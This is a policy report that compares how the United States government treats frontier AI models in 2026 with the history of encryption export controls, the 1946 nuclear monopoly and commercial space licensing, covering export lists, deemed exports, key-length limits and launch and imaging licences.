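# Encryption and commercial space as precedents for how the United States government treats AI

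## What would it mean for a government to treat AI like an earlier technology?

People forecasting how governments will handle advanced artificial intelligence often reason from an earlier technology, usually nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States made producing bomb material a state monopoly and imposed secrecy on the related knowledge. Encryption and commercial space are rival precedents from American history. For about two decades the government classed strong encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, as a munition that companies could not freely sell abroad. Around 2000 it mostly stopped restricting those sales. In commercial space, private companies build rockets and satellites but need government permission to launch them, to photograph the Earth from orbit and to sell much of the hardware to foreigners.

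Washington's treatment of AI in 2026 is hard to place among these. America's frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time) were privately owned and sold to the public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic, one of the leading developers, described its Fable 5 as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A government that saw such a product as a kind of bomb would hardly have allowed its sale. But the same government had for years restricted exports of the advanced chips that train these models, and on June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Public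 access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). During the shutdown OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, said it was limiting the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) called this the latest step in an "unprecedented" government vetting of AI products.

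A company could own a frontier model outright, sell it around the world, and then have to withdraw it within hours of receiving a letter. Which earlier technology, if any, would have led someone to expect that combination?

### Predicting and recommending

A precedent can be used to predict what a government will do or to recommend what it should do. Writers on AI often shift from one to the other. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024), a researcher at the policy institute RAND, clearly uses precedents to make recommendations. Vermeer considers how nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering were governed, and which kinds of AI each approach would suit. An international structure like the nuclear one might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. Vermeer is wary of the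 encryption model, arguing that American controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that the determined users who most worried the security agencies got it anyway and the policy weakened cybersecurity at home.

Even if Vermeer is right about all of this, officials who face a similar technology with similar powers may well repeat a policy that turned out badly. Encryption could therefore help forecast AI policy even if it is a poor model to follow. Officials can also favour a comparison that the government then doesn't follow. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order on security review before release, and likened such review to the approval of new drugs. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order that the president signed on June 2, set up a voluntary framework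 and disclaimed any mandatory licence. The letter to Anthropic came ten days later. An observer could not have predicted it from either Hassett's comparison or the text of the order, which is a good reason to judge precedents against what the government does to companies.

The question is which precedent best describes and predicts how the United States government treats AI. The focus is on the United States because all three histories are American and involve some of the same agencies, and because most of the frontier models that allied countries use come from American companies. The claim that "the government will treat AI like encryption" is too vague to be wrong. A prediction has to specify which tool officials will use, what they will use it on, and whether they will tighten or relax their controls over time.

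### Six tools, from ownership to agreement

The table sets out the main tools in rough order of severity, by how much of a company's legal freedom each one takes away.

| Tool | What it means for a company | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The state holds title to the material or the plant; a company can at most run it under contract | Uranium enriched for bombs, from 1946 |
| Secrecy of knowledge | People may not pass on what they know, even if the government never supplied it | Data on making atomic weapons, from 1946 |
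| Licence to operate | The company owns the technology but needs permission before using it, even at home | A launch licence for a rocket |
| Licence to export | The company may sell freely at home but needs permission before foreigners get the product | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Conditions on government purchases | The company may refuse the government's terms and lose its custom | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
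| Voluntary agreement | The company may say no | Testing agreements between developers and the government |

This order can change in practice. An export licence should not affect the home market, but after the June letter Americans also lost access to two models for 18 days, because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. During that time, the effect was harsher than that of most operating licences.

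Purchasing conditions can also affect companies that aren't part of the purchase. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military would use its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the department. The announcement gave even contractors that had never sold the Pentagon any AI a reason to drop Anthropic.

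Voluntary agreements are the hardest tool to classify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal testing office, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release, according to Rasser. A developer may lawfully refuse, but the testing office and the bureau that writes export letters are both in the Commerce Department, so one cabinet secretary oversees both the request and a possible penalty for refusing it. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the review arrangements that grew out of the June 2 order a "de facto" licensing system. Whether that description is fair depends on what happens to a company that declines, not on whether the framework is called voluntary.

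### The two export lists

Export control figures in both rival precedents, and the details matter because encryption and satellites each moved between two lists.

The State Department keeps the Munitions List, which covers weapons, other military items and related technical data, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. The Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. According to the U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2020), items outside the State Department's jurisdiction fall, with few exceptions, under the Commerce Department's. An exporter's main question is therefore which department has jurisdiction.

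The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes how State Department and Commerce Department controls differ. A company that makes anything on the Munitions List must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. Nearly every export of a listed item needs a licence, and the requirement depends on the item, regardless of the buyer. A foreign-made product stays under State Department control if it contains even one American component from the Munitions List, whatever the component's value. Commerce's rules are less strict, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination, the user and the use as well as the item. For most goods on Commerce's list, a foreign-made product is not controlled if no more than 25% of its content is controlled American content. Exporters can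 also appeal a refusal on grounds of foreign availability, and Commerce may reverse it if buyers can readily get a comparable product from a non-American source.

In 2019 only 0.4% of American exports by value needed a Commerce licence. The department approved about 85% of applications for physical goods, denied just over 1% and returned the rest. The low denial rate somewhat understates how restrictive the system is, since exporters who expect a denial often do not apply. Even so, moving an item from the Munitions List to the Commerce list does loosen the controls on it. The Obama administration moved many less sensitive military parts to the Commerce list. Between 2010 and 2018 the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56% and Commerce's rose by 55%, but the combined total dropped from 104,133 applications to 71,294, because Commerce had exceptions that spared many exporters from applying.

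The Commerce Department can also require a licence for goods that are not on its list, because of who will use them or for what. Its regulations cover nearly all goods of American origin. It can impose the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. Commerce had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes them as the likely legal route for the June order, though the government had not published the order's legal basis.

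### Exports that never leave the country

Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a regulation from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the translated form that machines run.

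Suppose an American company employs an Indian engineer on a temporary visa. If the company would need a licence to send a piece of controlled source code to India, it also needs one before it shows the engineer that code in San Francisco. The requirement ends if the engineer becomes an American citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* also lists an exemption for "protected individuals", a legal category that includes refugees. In 2019 about 44% of the deemed-export licences the bureau reviewed involved Chinese nationals.

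The deemed-export rule directly affects AI laboratories because they employ many foreign researchers. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order, he explicitly said that deemed exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

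### What there is to control in an AI model

Officials who want to control an AI model can choose what to treat as the controlled item, whereas with a missile the item is obvious. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without anyone's permission. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers or a cloud company's, and users send in requests and get back answers. These models are called hosted, and they include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

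A government can have a hosted model shut off more easily than an open-weight one. Anthropic could shut off its hosted models within hours because every request passed through machines it controlled. Nobody can do that to an open-weight model after release, since the copies are on other people's computers. But export rules fit the transfer of weights better than the everyday use of a hosted model. Weights are a file, and sending a file abroad looks like an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control. When a foreign user queries a hosted model, the weights stay where they are, and it is far from clear that anything has been exported.

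In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed AI models on the Commerce Control List but left open-weight models uncontrolled, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

### The nuclear monopoly of 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* is the baseline for comparison because it used the two most severe tools together. It created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it title to all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission judged able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. The government compensated the previous owners. The Commission also became the sole owner of every plant that could make such material, except research facilities too small to yield enough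 for a bomb in a reasonable time.

Private companies could run the government's plants under contract and with frequent inspection, but they could not own the plants, import or export the material, or make it abroad. Any commercial use needed a licence, which the Commission could issue only after it had reported on that use to Congress and Congress had then been in session for 90 days. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for making the material or for weapons. It still allowed private research and told the Commission to fund it.

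The act controlled knowledge in the same way. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. A physicist's new calculation on any of these subjects was restricted as soon as it existed, without an official having to classify it, which is why people later called such information "born secret". Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. An earlier draft of the bill had favoured openness, with a section titled "Dissemination of Information" that called for release "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The full monopoly lasted eight years, until Congress let private companies own reactors under licence in 1954.

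## How did the United States control encryption, and why did it mostly stop?

The government had a near-monopoly on cryptography until the 1970s, mostly because almost nobody else wanted it, although cryptography never had an equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the best techniques were classified, and soldiers, diplomats and spies were nearly their only users. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, dominated the subject. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare cryptography in those years to nuclear energy, describing it as an almost entirely military technology. The State Department put all cryptography on the Munitions List, whatever its function or intended use.

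This changed once businesses began sending data between computers. In 1977 the government adopted an IBM cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for unclassified data, and banks and other companies began using it too. Its secret key is 56 bits (ones or zeros) long. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history, the NSA had pressed IBM for a 48-bit key, which would have been easier to break, and they compromised on 56. In 1979 the NSA's director publicly denied that the agency had tampered with the standard.

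### Pressure on researchers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older ciphers, two people had to agree on a secret key before they could communicate. In a public-key system, each person has two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely over an open network. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but according to its internal history, it still "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". This position was close to the "born secret" idea in the 1946 act, but no statute supported it.

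In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University, to warn that publishing work on cryptography might break the arms-traffic rules. He gave only a home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal and that the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Two graduate students let Hellman present their papers, partly because Stanford could more easily justify defending a professor. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action.

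Officials also tried to control encryption through patent law. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. He could face two years in prison for describing his own invention. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after protests and press coverage (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

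The NSA also gained influence through research funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a widely used public-key system. It warned that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men discuss funding with the NSA instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his work would be classified. The foundation funded both, but Adleman's grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms.

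### Voluntary prepublication review

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. The NSA's history calls the proposal "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free trade from Pentagon restrictions, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that affected academic freedom.

So Inman looked for an agreement instead. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

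Under the proposed system, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it with requests for any changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could decline to take part or to follow the advice without penalty under the system, but the arms-traffic rules still covered technical data, and a grant like Adleman's carried its own obligations.

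By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, both of which were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein doubted that this kind of review would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was also an expert user of the technology. Even so, it worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, since the journal was considering each manuscript while the NSA reviewed it.

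Davida, the study group's only dissenter, had warned that voluntary review could be a first step toward compulsory review, but review did not become compulsory. Accounts differ on how long the arrangement lasted. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes since it began. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

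### How munitions rules applied to software

The government had failed to control research, but it could still control product exports. A company that wanted to sell encryption software abroad had to apply to the State Department, which took the NSA's advice. Until 1983 every export needed a separate licence for a specified product and customer. This rule suited artillery better than software, because companies often sold software through resellers who did not know or would not name the final buyer. Approval could take months. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) notes that the department could refuse on very general grounds, that no court could review its decision, and that the department could ignore whether similar products were already available from foreign suppliers.

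Officials made exceptions over time. They let banks use strong encryption for money transfers, and by 1990 they had moved products that only checked identity or detected tampering to the Commerce Control List. In 1992, after a deal with the software industry, they began doing the same for mass-market programs that kept data secret with keys of no more than 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and supposed it was a political compromise.

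The State Department and the NSA even claimed control over programs that contained no encryption, if the programs had a socket where a user could plug it in. When a product moved to the Commerce list, usually only its object code moved. The source code did the same job but generally stayed on the Munitions List because it was easier to modify.

A short calculation shows what the 40-bit limit meant. Someone who intercepts a message can try every possible key. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate attacked one with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. Checking all of them at that speed takes

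2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

and on average the right key turns up halfway through. The student needed eight days.

Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. A 56-bit DES key would take the same machine about 2,750 years, though a government with thousands of faster machines could finish much sooner. A 128-bit key would take the student's machine about 1.3 × 10²⁵ years. Even a billion computers, each a billion times faster, would need about 13 million years, so an attacker would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

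Diffie and Landau argue that even encryption as weak as 40-bit would have obstructed the NSA's bulk interception if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, so it cannot spend days breaking each one.

### Legal at home, but often weaker

Americans could legally use encryption of any strength in the United States throughout this period. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* confirms that no statute restricted domestic use, and according to Diffie and Landau, nobody seriously tried to get Congress to pass one.

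Export rules also affected the home market. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A second, stronger version for Americans was expensive to build and had to work with the export version, and foreign customers could see from it that they were getting the weaker product. Companies therefore had good reason to sell the weak version to everyone. Diffie and Landau think that the government came to value the controls at least as much for this domestic effect as for the foreign one. The National Research Council also thought that the government had aims beyond slowing the spread of strong encryption abroad. Any company that hoped to export had to show its product to officials, who could then monitor the industry and influence what it built.

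### Clipper and the Zimmermann investigation

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted phone that used DES. Officials feared that a mass market in such phones would defeat lawful wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House offered an alternative, the Clipper chip. It used a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, much stronger than DES, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between federal agencies. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could obtain the parts, combine them and listen.

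Nearly all the written comments on the proposed standard opposed it. The government still adopted it in February 1994, as a voluntary standard for its agencies and any willing company. AT&T put the chip in its phone, and a large Defense Department purchase in 1995 specified 750,000 encryption cards that used the same cipher. But few others wanted it, and Diffie and Landau report that most people considered it a failure.

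Meanwhile, a federal grand jury in San Jose was investigating the programmer Philip Zimmermann. He had written Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies had spread over the internet. The investigation lasted more than a year and ended without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that it ended partly because MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. Prosecutors would have had to explain why it was a crime to export the code as a file but not as a book.

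### The controls loosen

In 1996 a National Research Council study requested by Congress concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Opponents of the government's policy had expected the study panel to endorse that policy, because thirteen of the sixteen members had received security clearances and many were former officials.

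The Clinton administration did not take this advice at first. In December 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict list, but the move alone did not free very much because much of the old system came with it. The State Department's licensing staff moved too, the Justice Department gained a vote on export policy, and the usual provisions on foreign availability did not apply. Companies could export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. Key recovery was a new name for key escrow, a term that, as Diffie and Landau put it, "had acquired a bad name".

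| Date | What companies could newly export | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products, with a promise to build key recovery; products of any strength that already had it | Interagency review |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without the promise; stronger ones for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers, health users and some online merchants | A one-time review; limits on most other strong products |
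| January 2000 | Products of any key length for private buyers; "retail" products for all buyers | Technical review, some sales reports, licences for other sales to governments |
| October 2000 | Sales to governments in the European Union and eight other countries, without a 30-day wait | Technical review |

At each step the government kept its bans on sales to embargoed countries.

The largest change came in January 2000 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). A company submitted its product for a single technical review and, unless the bureau objected, could start selling it after 30 days to private buyers anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Programmers who posted open source code needed no review, but they had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it. The rule also let foreign nationals work on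 encryption for American companies in the United States without an export licence.

### What the rules still require

Encryption is still on the Commerce Control List. By default, controlled encryption products need an export licence for every destination except Canada (2010 rule, Federal Register). But companies rarely need to apply for one, because they can rely on a standing permission with conditions, called License Exception ENC.

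Exporters classify most ordinary products themselves and file a yearly report, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual self-classification*. More sensitive products, such as tools for breaking into networks, require a classification request, a 30-day wait and sales reports twice a year. The Bureau's *License Exception ENC* (2024) lets companies sell code-breaking products to private buyers but not to foreign governments, and it excludes the most heavily embargoed countries. Exports outside these terms need an individual licence.

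The regulations no longer cover public source code, except that anyone who publishes code for "non-standard cryptography" (roughly, a cipher that no recognised standards body has approved) must notify the bureau. Until 2021, publishers of encryption code generally had to do this, and the bureau expected the change to cut such notifications by 80%, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

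For the maker of a messaging app, all this amounts to paperwork. But the licence requirement is still the default, and the Commerce Department could narrow the exception with a new rule.

### Weak encryption outlived the rules

The 1992 deal also set a 512-bit limit on keys for the public-key part of a program, which two computers use to agree on a secret key. Public-key systems need longer keys than secret-key systems do because attackers have faster methods than trying every possible key. Software makers built "export-grade" modes to meet these limits, and many web servers still supported those modes long after 2000.

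In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit the export-grade encryption that many browsers and servers still supported. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could trick them into using an export-grade key, even when both supported stronger ones, and then break it. When the first of these attacks, FREAK, was disclosed in March, scans found that about 37% of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted would accept such keys. David Adrian and colleagues described a second attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), and found that 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. After a week of preparatory computing, they could break a typical connection in about a minute. These findings strongly support Vermeer's complaint that the controls weakened cybersecurity at home.

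### Why did the government retreat?

The causes of the retreat matter when using encryption to forecast policy on another technology, because that technology may not face the same pressures. Diffie and Landau put the internet first among the causes. Online commerce created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore, and American companies stood to lose foreign customers to rivals. The military also wanted to buy cheaper commercial products with good security, which companies had little reason to make if they could not export them. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the new policy in September 1999, was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

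The industry had been making its case for years, though, and in 1996 the administration responded with key recovery. Pressure from Congress probably explains the timing better. Members had introduced bills to take discretion over encryption exports away from the executive. The early versions lacked the votes to override a veto, but in 1999 one got through five House committees and was headed for the floor when Gore made the announcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that two of those committees, Armed Services and Intelligence, had approved much more restrictive versions, so the bill might not have passed in a form that industry liked. Still, by changing its own rules, the administration avoided a statute that would have bound its successors.

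Courts mattered too. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein* that requiring a license for encryption source code violated free speech, though other courts had sided with the government. The threat of a Supreme Court defeat helps to explain why the January 2000 rule was so generous to people who published source code. I think it explains much less about the rule's treatment of finished commercial products, where the free-speech argument was weaker.

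The spread of knowledge doesn't seem enough to explain why the government mostly stopped controlling encryption. Academics had published the central ideas by 1977, but the government kept restricting products for more than two decades. The National Research Council found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, because few foreign companies built it into general-purpose products. Inman recalled that for years "You had a supply but no demand for it." Open-source software did later make the rules harder to enforce, since there was often no single manufacturer to license and foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system themselves.

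The strongest evidence that the United States loosened its controls for commercial reasons is that it matched Europe's looser rules. In the January 2000 rule, officials promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if the European Union freed its own encryption trade. European ministers announced that change in June, and the Clinton administration followed on July 17.

The NSA also kept some useful export controls. The January 2000 rule still required licences for many sales to foreign governments, and it kept products for protecting large communications networks out of the lightly controlled retail category. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems are the main target of American interception. They add that the intelligence agencies had already become less vocal, because officials had increasingly justified the controls by the needs of the police,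 and the resulting proposals did little to help bulk surveillance abroad.

The new policy stayed in place after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few weeks after the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he quietly dropped the idea.

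## How did private space companies come to operate under government licences?

Export control now means paperwork for most companies that sell encryption abroad, but space companies never gained that much freedom. They own their rockets and satellites, but they need a licence to launch, another to photograph the Earth, and often an export licence before foreigners can buy the hardware or see the designs. Congress and successive presidents created these controls at different times. Officials have loosened the launch and imaging rules fairly steadily, while satellites were taken off the Munitions List, put back on it, and then mostly taken off again.

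One reason for licensing is international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each country responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of them. If an American company breaks the treaty, the United States is treated as having broken it, and a country that launches an object may have to pay for damage it causes. Goehring (2023), a Defense Department lawyer, notes in *U.S. Commercial Space Regulation* that the treaty lets each country choose how to supervise its companies. The United States chose licences, which several agencies issue. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a science agency in the Commerce Department, licenses imaging from space.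 The government needs no FAA licence for launches it carries out for itself, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Navigating U.S. Commercial Space Regulations*.

### Permission to launch

In 1982 a Texas company, Space Services, wanted to launch a small rocket from an island in the Gulf of Mexico. No agency was in charge of private launches, so the company needed approvals from several. The State Department treated the launch as an arms export because rockets were classed as munitions and this one would leave the country. President Reagan put the Transportation Department in charge of private launches in February 1984, and Congress made this law in October with the Commercial Space Launch Act. The department's Federal Aviation Administration later took over the job.

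Private launch companies still had few customers, because NASA was carrying commercial satellites on the space shuttle at subsidised prices. After the Challenger disaster in 1986, Reagan took most of those satellites off the shuttle, and their owners had to find other rockets.

A company needs a licence for any launch from American territory, and an American company needs one wherever in the world it launches. Most of the FAA's review concerns public safety. Under the current rules, the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among people not involved in a launch may not exceed 0.0001, or one for every 10,000 launches. No individual may face a risk above one in a million. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts as many as 507 a year by 2036, according to Walsh, in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. If every operation in 2025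 had carried the maximum permitted risk, the expected toll would have been

204 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.02 casualties a year

or one about every 49 years. With 507 operations it would be one about every 20 years, because the limit applies to each operation and not to the industry as a whole.

The FAA also examines the payload, unless another agency already licenses it, and asks the Pentagon, the State Department and others whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy. Officials can refuse a launch on those grounds even if it is safe.

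Finally, the company must insure itself against claims from outsiders. The FAA estimates the largest loss that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening, and the company buys cover for that amount, up to $500 million. In 1988 Congress promised that the government would pay larger claims, up to a ceiling, if Congress approved the money.

The statute limits the FAA's discretion much more than the munitions rules limited the State Department's. An applicant who meets the requirements is entitled to a licence. The FAA has 180 days to decide once it accepts an application. If it hasn't decided after 120 days, it must explain the delay. If it misses the deadline, it must report that to Congress, but the applicant doesn't automatically get a licence. A rejected applicant can ask for a hearing and then go to court, whereas no court could review the State Department's refusals of encryption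 exports.

These protections have limits. The 180 days start only when the FAA accepts the application, and a company can spend months in discussions before that. The FAA can also halt a licensed launch immediately if it finds a danger to the public or to national security, and the order stays in effect while the company appeals.

### Setting the result and leaving the method open

The FAA's older safety rules covered different kinds of vehicle separately and often prescribed equipment and methods. The FAA's *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019) proposed a single set of rules for all vehicles. The agency issued the final version in 2020, known as Part 450 after its place in the federal code. Part 450 is performance-based, meaning it sets the level of safety and lets the company propose how to reach it. For instance, a company might avoid fitting the self-destruct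 system that a larger rocket needs by showing that its small rocket does not have enough energy to leave an empty stretch of desert.

One Part 450 licence can cover many missions, several versions of a vehicle and more than one launch site. The FAA kept the old rules in force alongside the new ones for five years. In March 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that all licensing would now be under Part 450, and that operators of established rockets, including SpaceX's Falcon 9, had switched to it by the deadline. It had issued 14 of the new licences since 2021, but because each can replace several old ones, that count is a poor measure of how hard they were to get.

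The licensing rules protect people on the ground, but Congress has mostly barred the FAA from protecting the people on board. Under a 2004 law, the agency may not regulate a vehicle's design or operation to protect its crew and passengers unless an accident has killed or seriously injured someone, or come close to it. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and the passengers must consent. Lawmakers wanted companies to gain experience before officials wrote detailed rules, so the industry calls the restriction the learning period. It was supposed to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, most recently to January 2028.

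### The 2026 proposal to waive environmental laws

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, that told the Transportation Department to reduce regulatory barriers to launches. The FAA responded in July 2026 with a proposal to waive requirements under 13 statutes for launch and re-entry licences, experimental permits and launch sites. Most of the 13 are environmental laws, including the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them.

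*Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) explains that the legal basis for dropping environmental reviews is a clause in the launch statute. Only after consulting the agencies concerned may the Secretary of Transportation excuse licence applicants from another law's requirement, if it is unnecessary for protecting public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The FAA argues that environmental reviews duplicate one another and delay launches without helping it protect any of those interests, and that it cannot keep up the reviews as traffic grows.

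According to Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), the listed requirements generally "shall not apply" to launch licensing, so officials would not decide these waivers case by case. The law firm thinks the scope of the secretary's waiver power could be challenged in court. The comment period closed on August 31.

Even if the proposed rule takes effect in full, a company will still need a launch licence, and the FAA will still check safety, insurance and the national security implications. The rule would give officials fewer grounds to delay or refuse a launch.

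### Shutter control

No private company was operating an imaging satellite when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992. Intelligence agencies held most of the sharp images taken from orbit. The act authorised the Commerce Department to license private systems, on condition that licensees preserved national security in operating them.

The Clinton administration set the terms for licensing private imaging satellites in a presidential directive in March 1994. Officials would look favourably on a satellite if its images were no better than those companies already sold, or planned to sell, on the world market. The licensee had to keep records of what its satellite photographed and let the government see them. The Commerce Department could also order the licensee to limit what it collected or sold when the secretary of defense or state judged that national security, international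 obligations or foreign policy required it. People in the industry call this power shutter control.

Licences set permanent limits too, especially on resolution. Resolution is roughly the width of ground that each dot in an image covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. For years American companies could not sell black-and-white images finer than 0.5 metres, even when their satellites could take them. In 2014 the Commerce Department allowed the largest company, DigitalGlobe, to sell images as fine as 0.25 metres. A 1996 law also bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are finer than those commonly available from other commercial sources.

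A company under shutter control has to be ready for an order at any time. The current rules, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020), require it to name a contact for such orders and to let officials inspect any part of its system while an order is in force. It must also be able to encrypt its satellite links with keys of at least 256 bits, whereas in the 1990s the government tried to limit most exported encryption to 40-bit keys. Officials have often found it easier to buy up images, or to ask a company to withhold them, than to use the formal power.

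### How the 2020 rule sorts satellites

American licence limits became less useful as foreign companies caught up. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) gives the example of radar satellites, which can take images at night and through cloud. American companies could not produce radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. By then more than 40 other countries had some kind of imaging system. The agency concluded that many of its national security conditions no longer worked or would soon stop working, and might have encouraged the foreign competition.

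NOAA's first attempt at reform, a 2019 draft rule, kept the old approach. It divided satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by fixed technical criteria. Companies objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. According to Breaking Defense (2020), the draft also reflected Pentagon worries about radar, and would have banned companies from sending radar data outside the United States. The final rule in May 2020 dropped both the risk groups and the ban on exporting radar data. It sorted satellites into three tiers by whether customers could already get comparable images elsewhere. The Space Review called this "a surprising turn of events" in the industry's favour.

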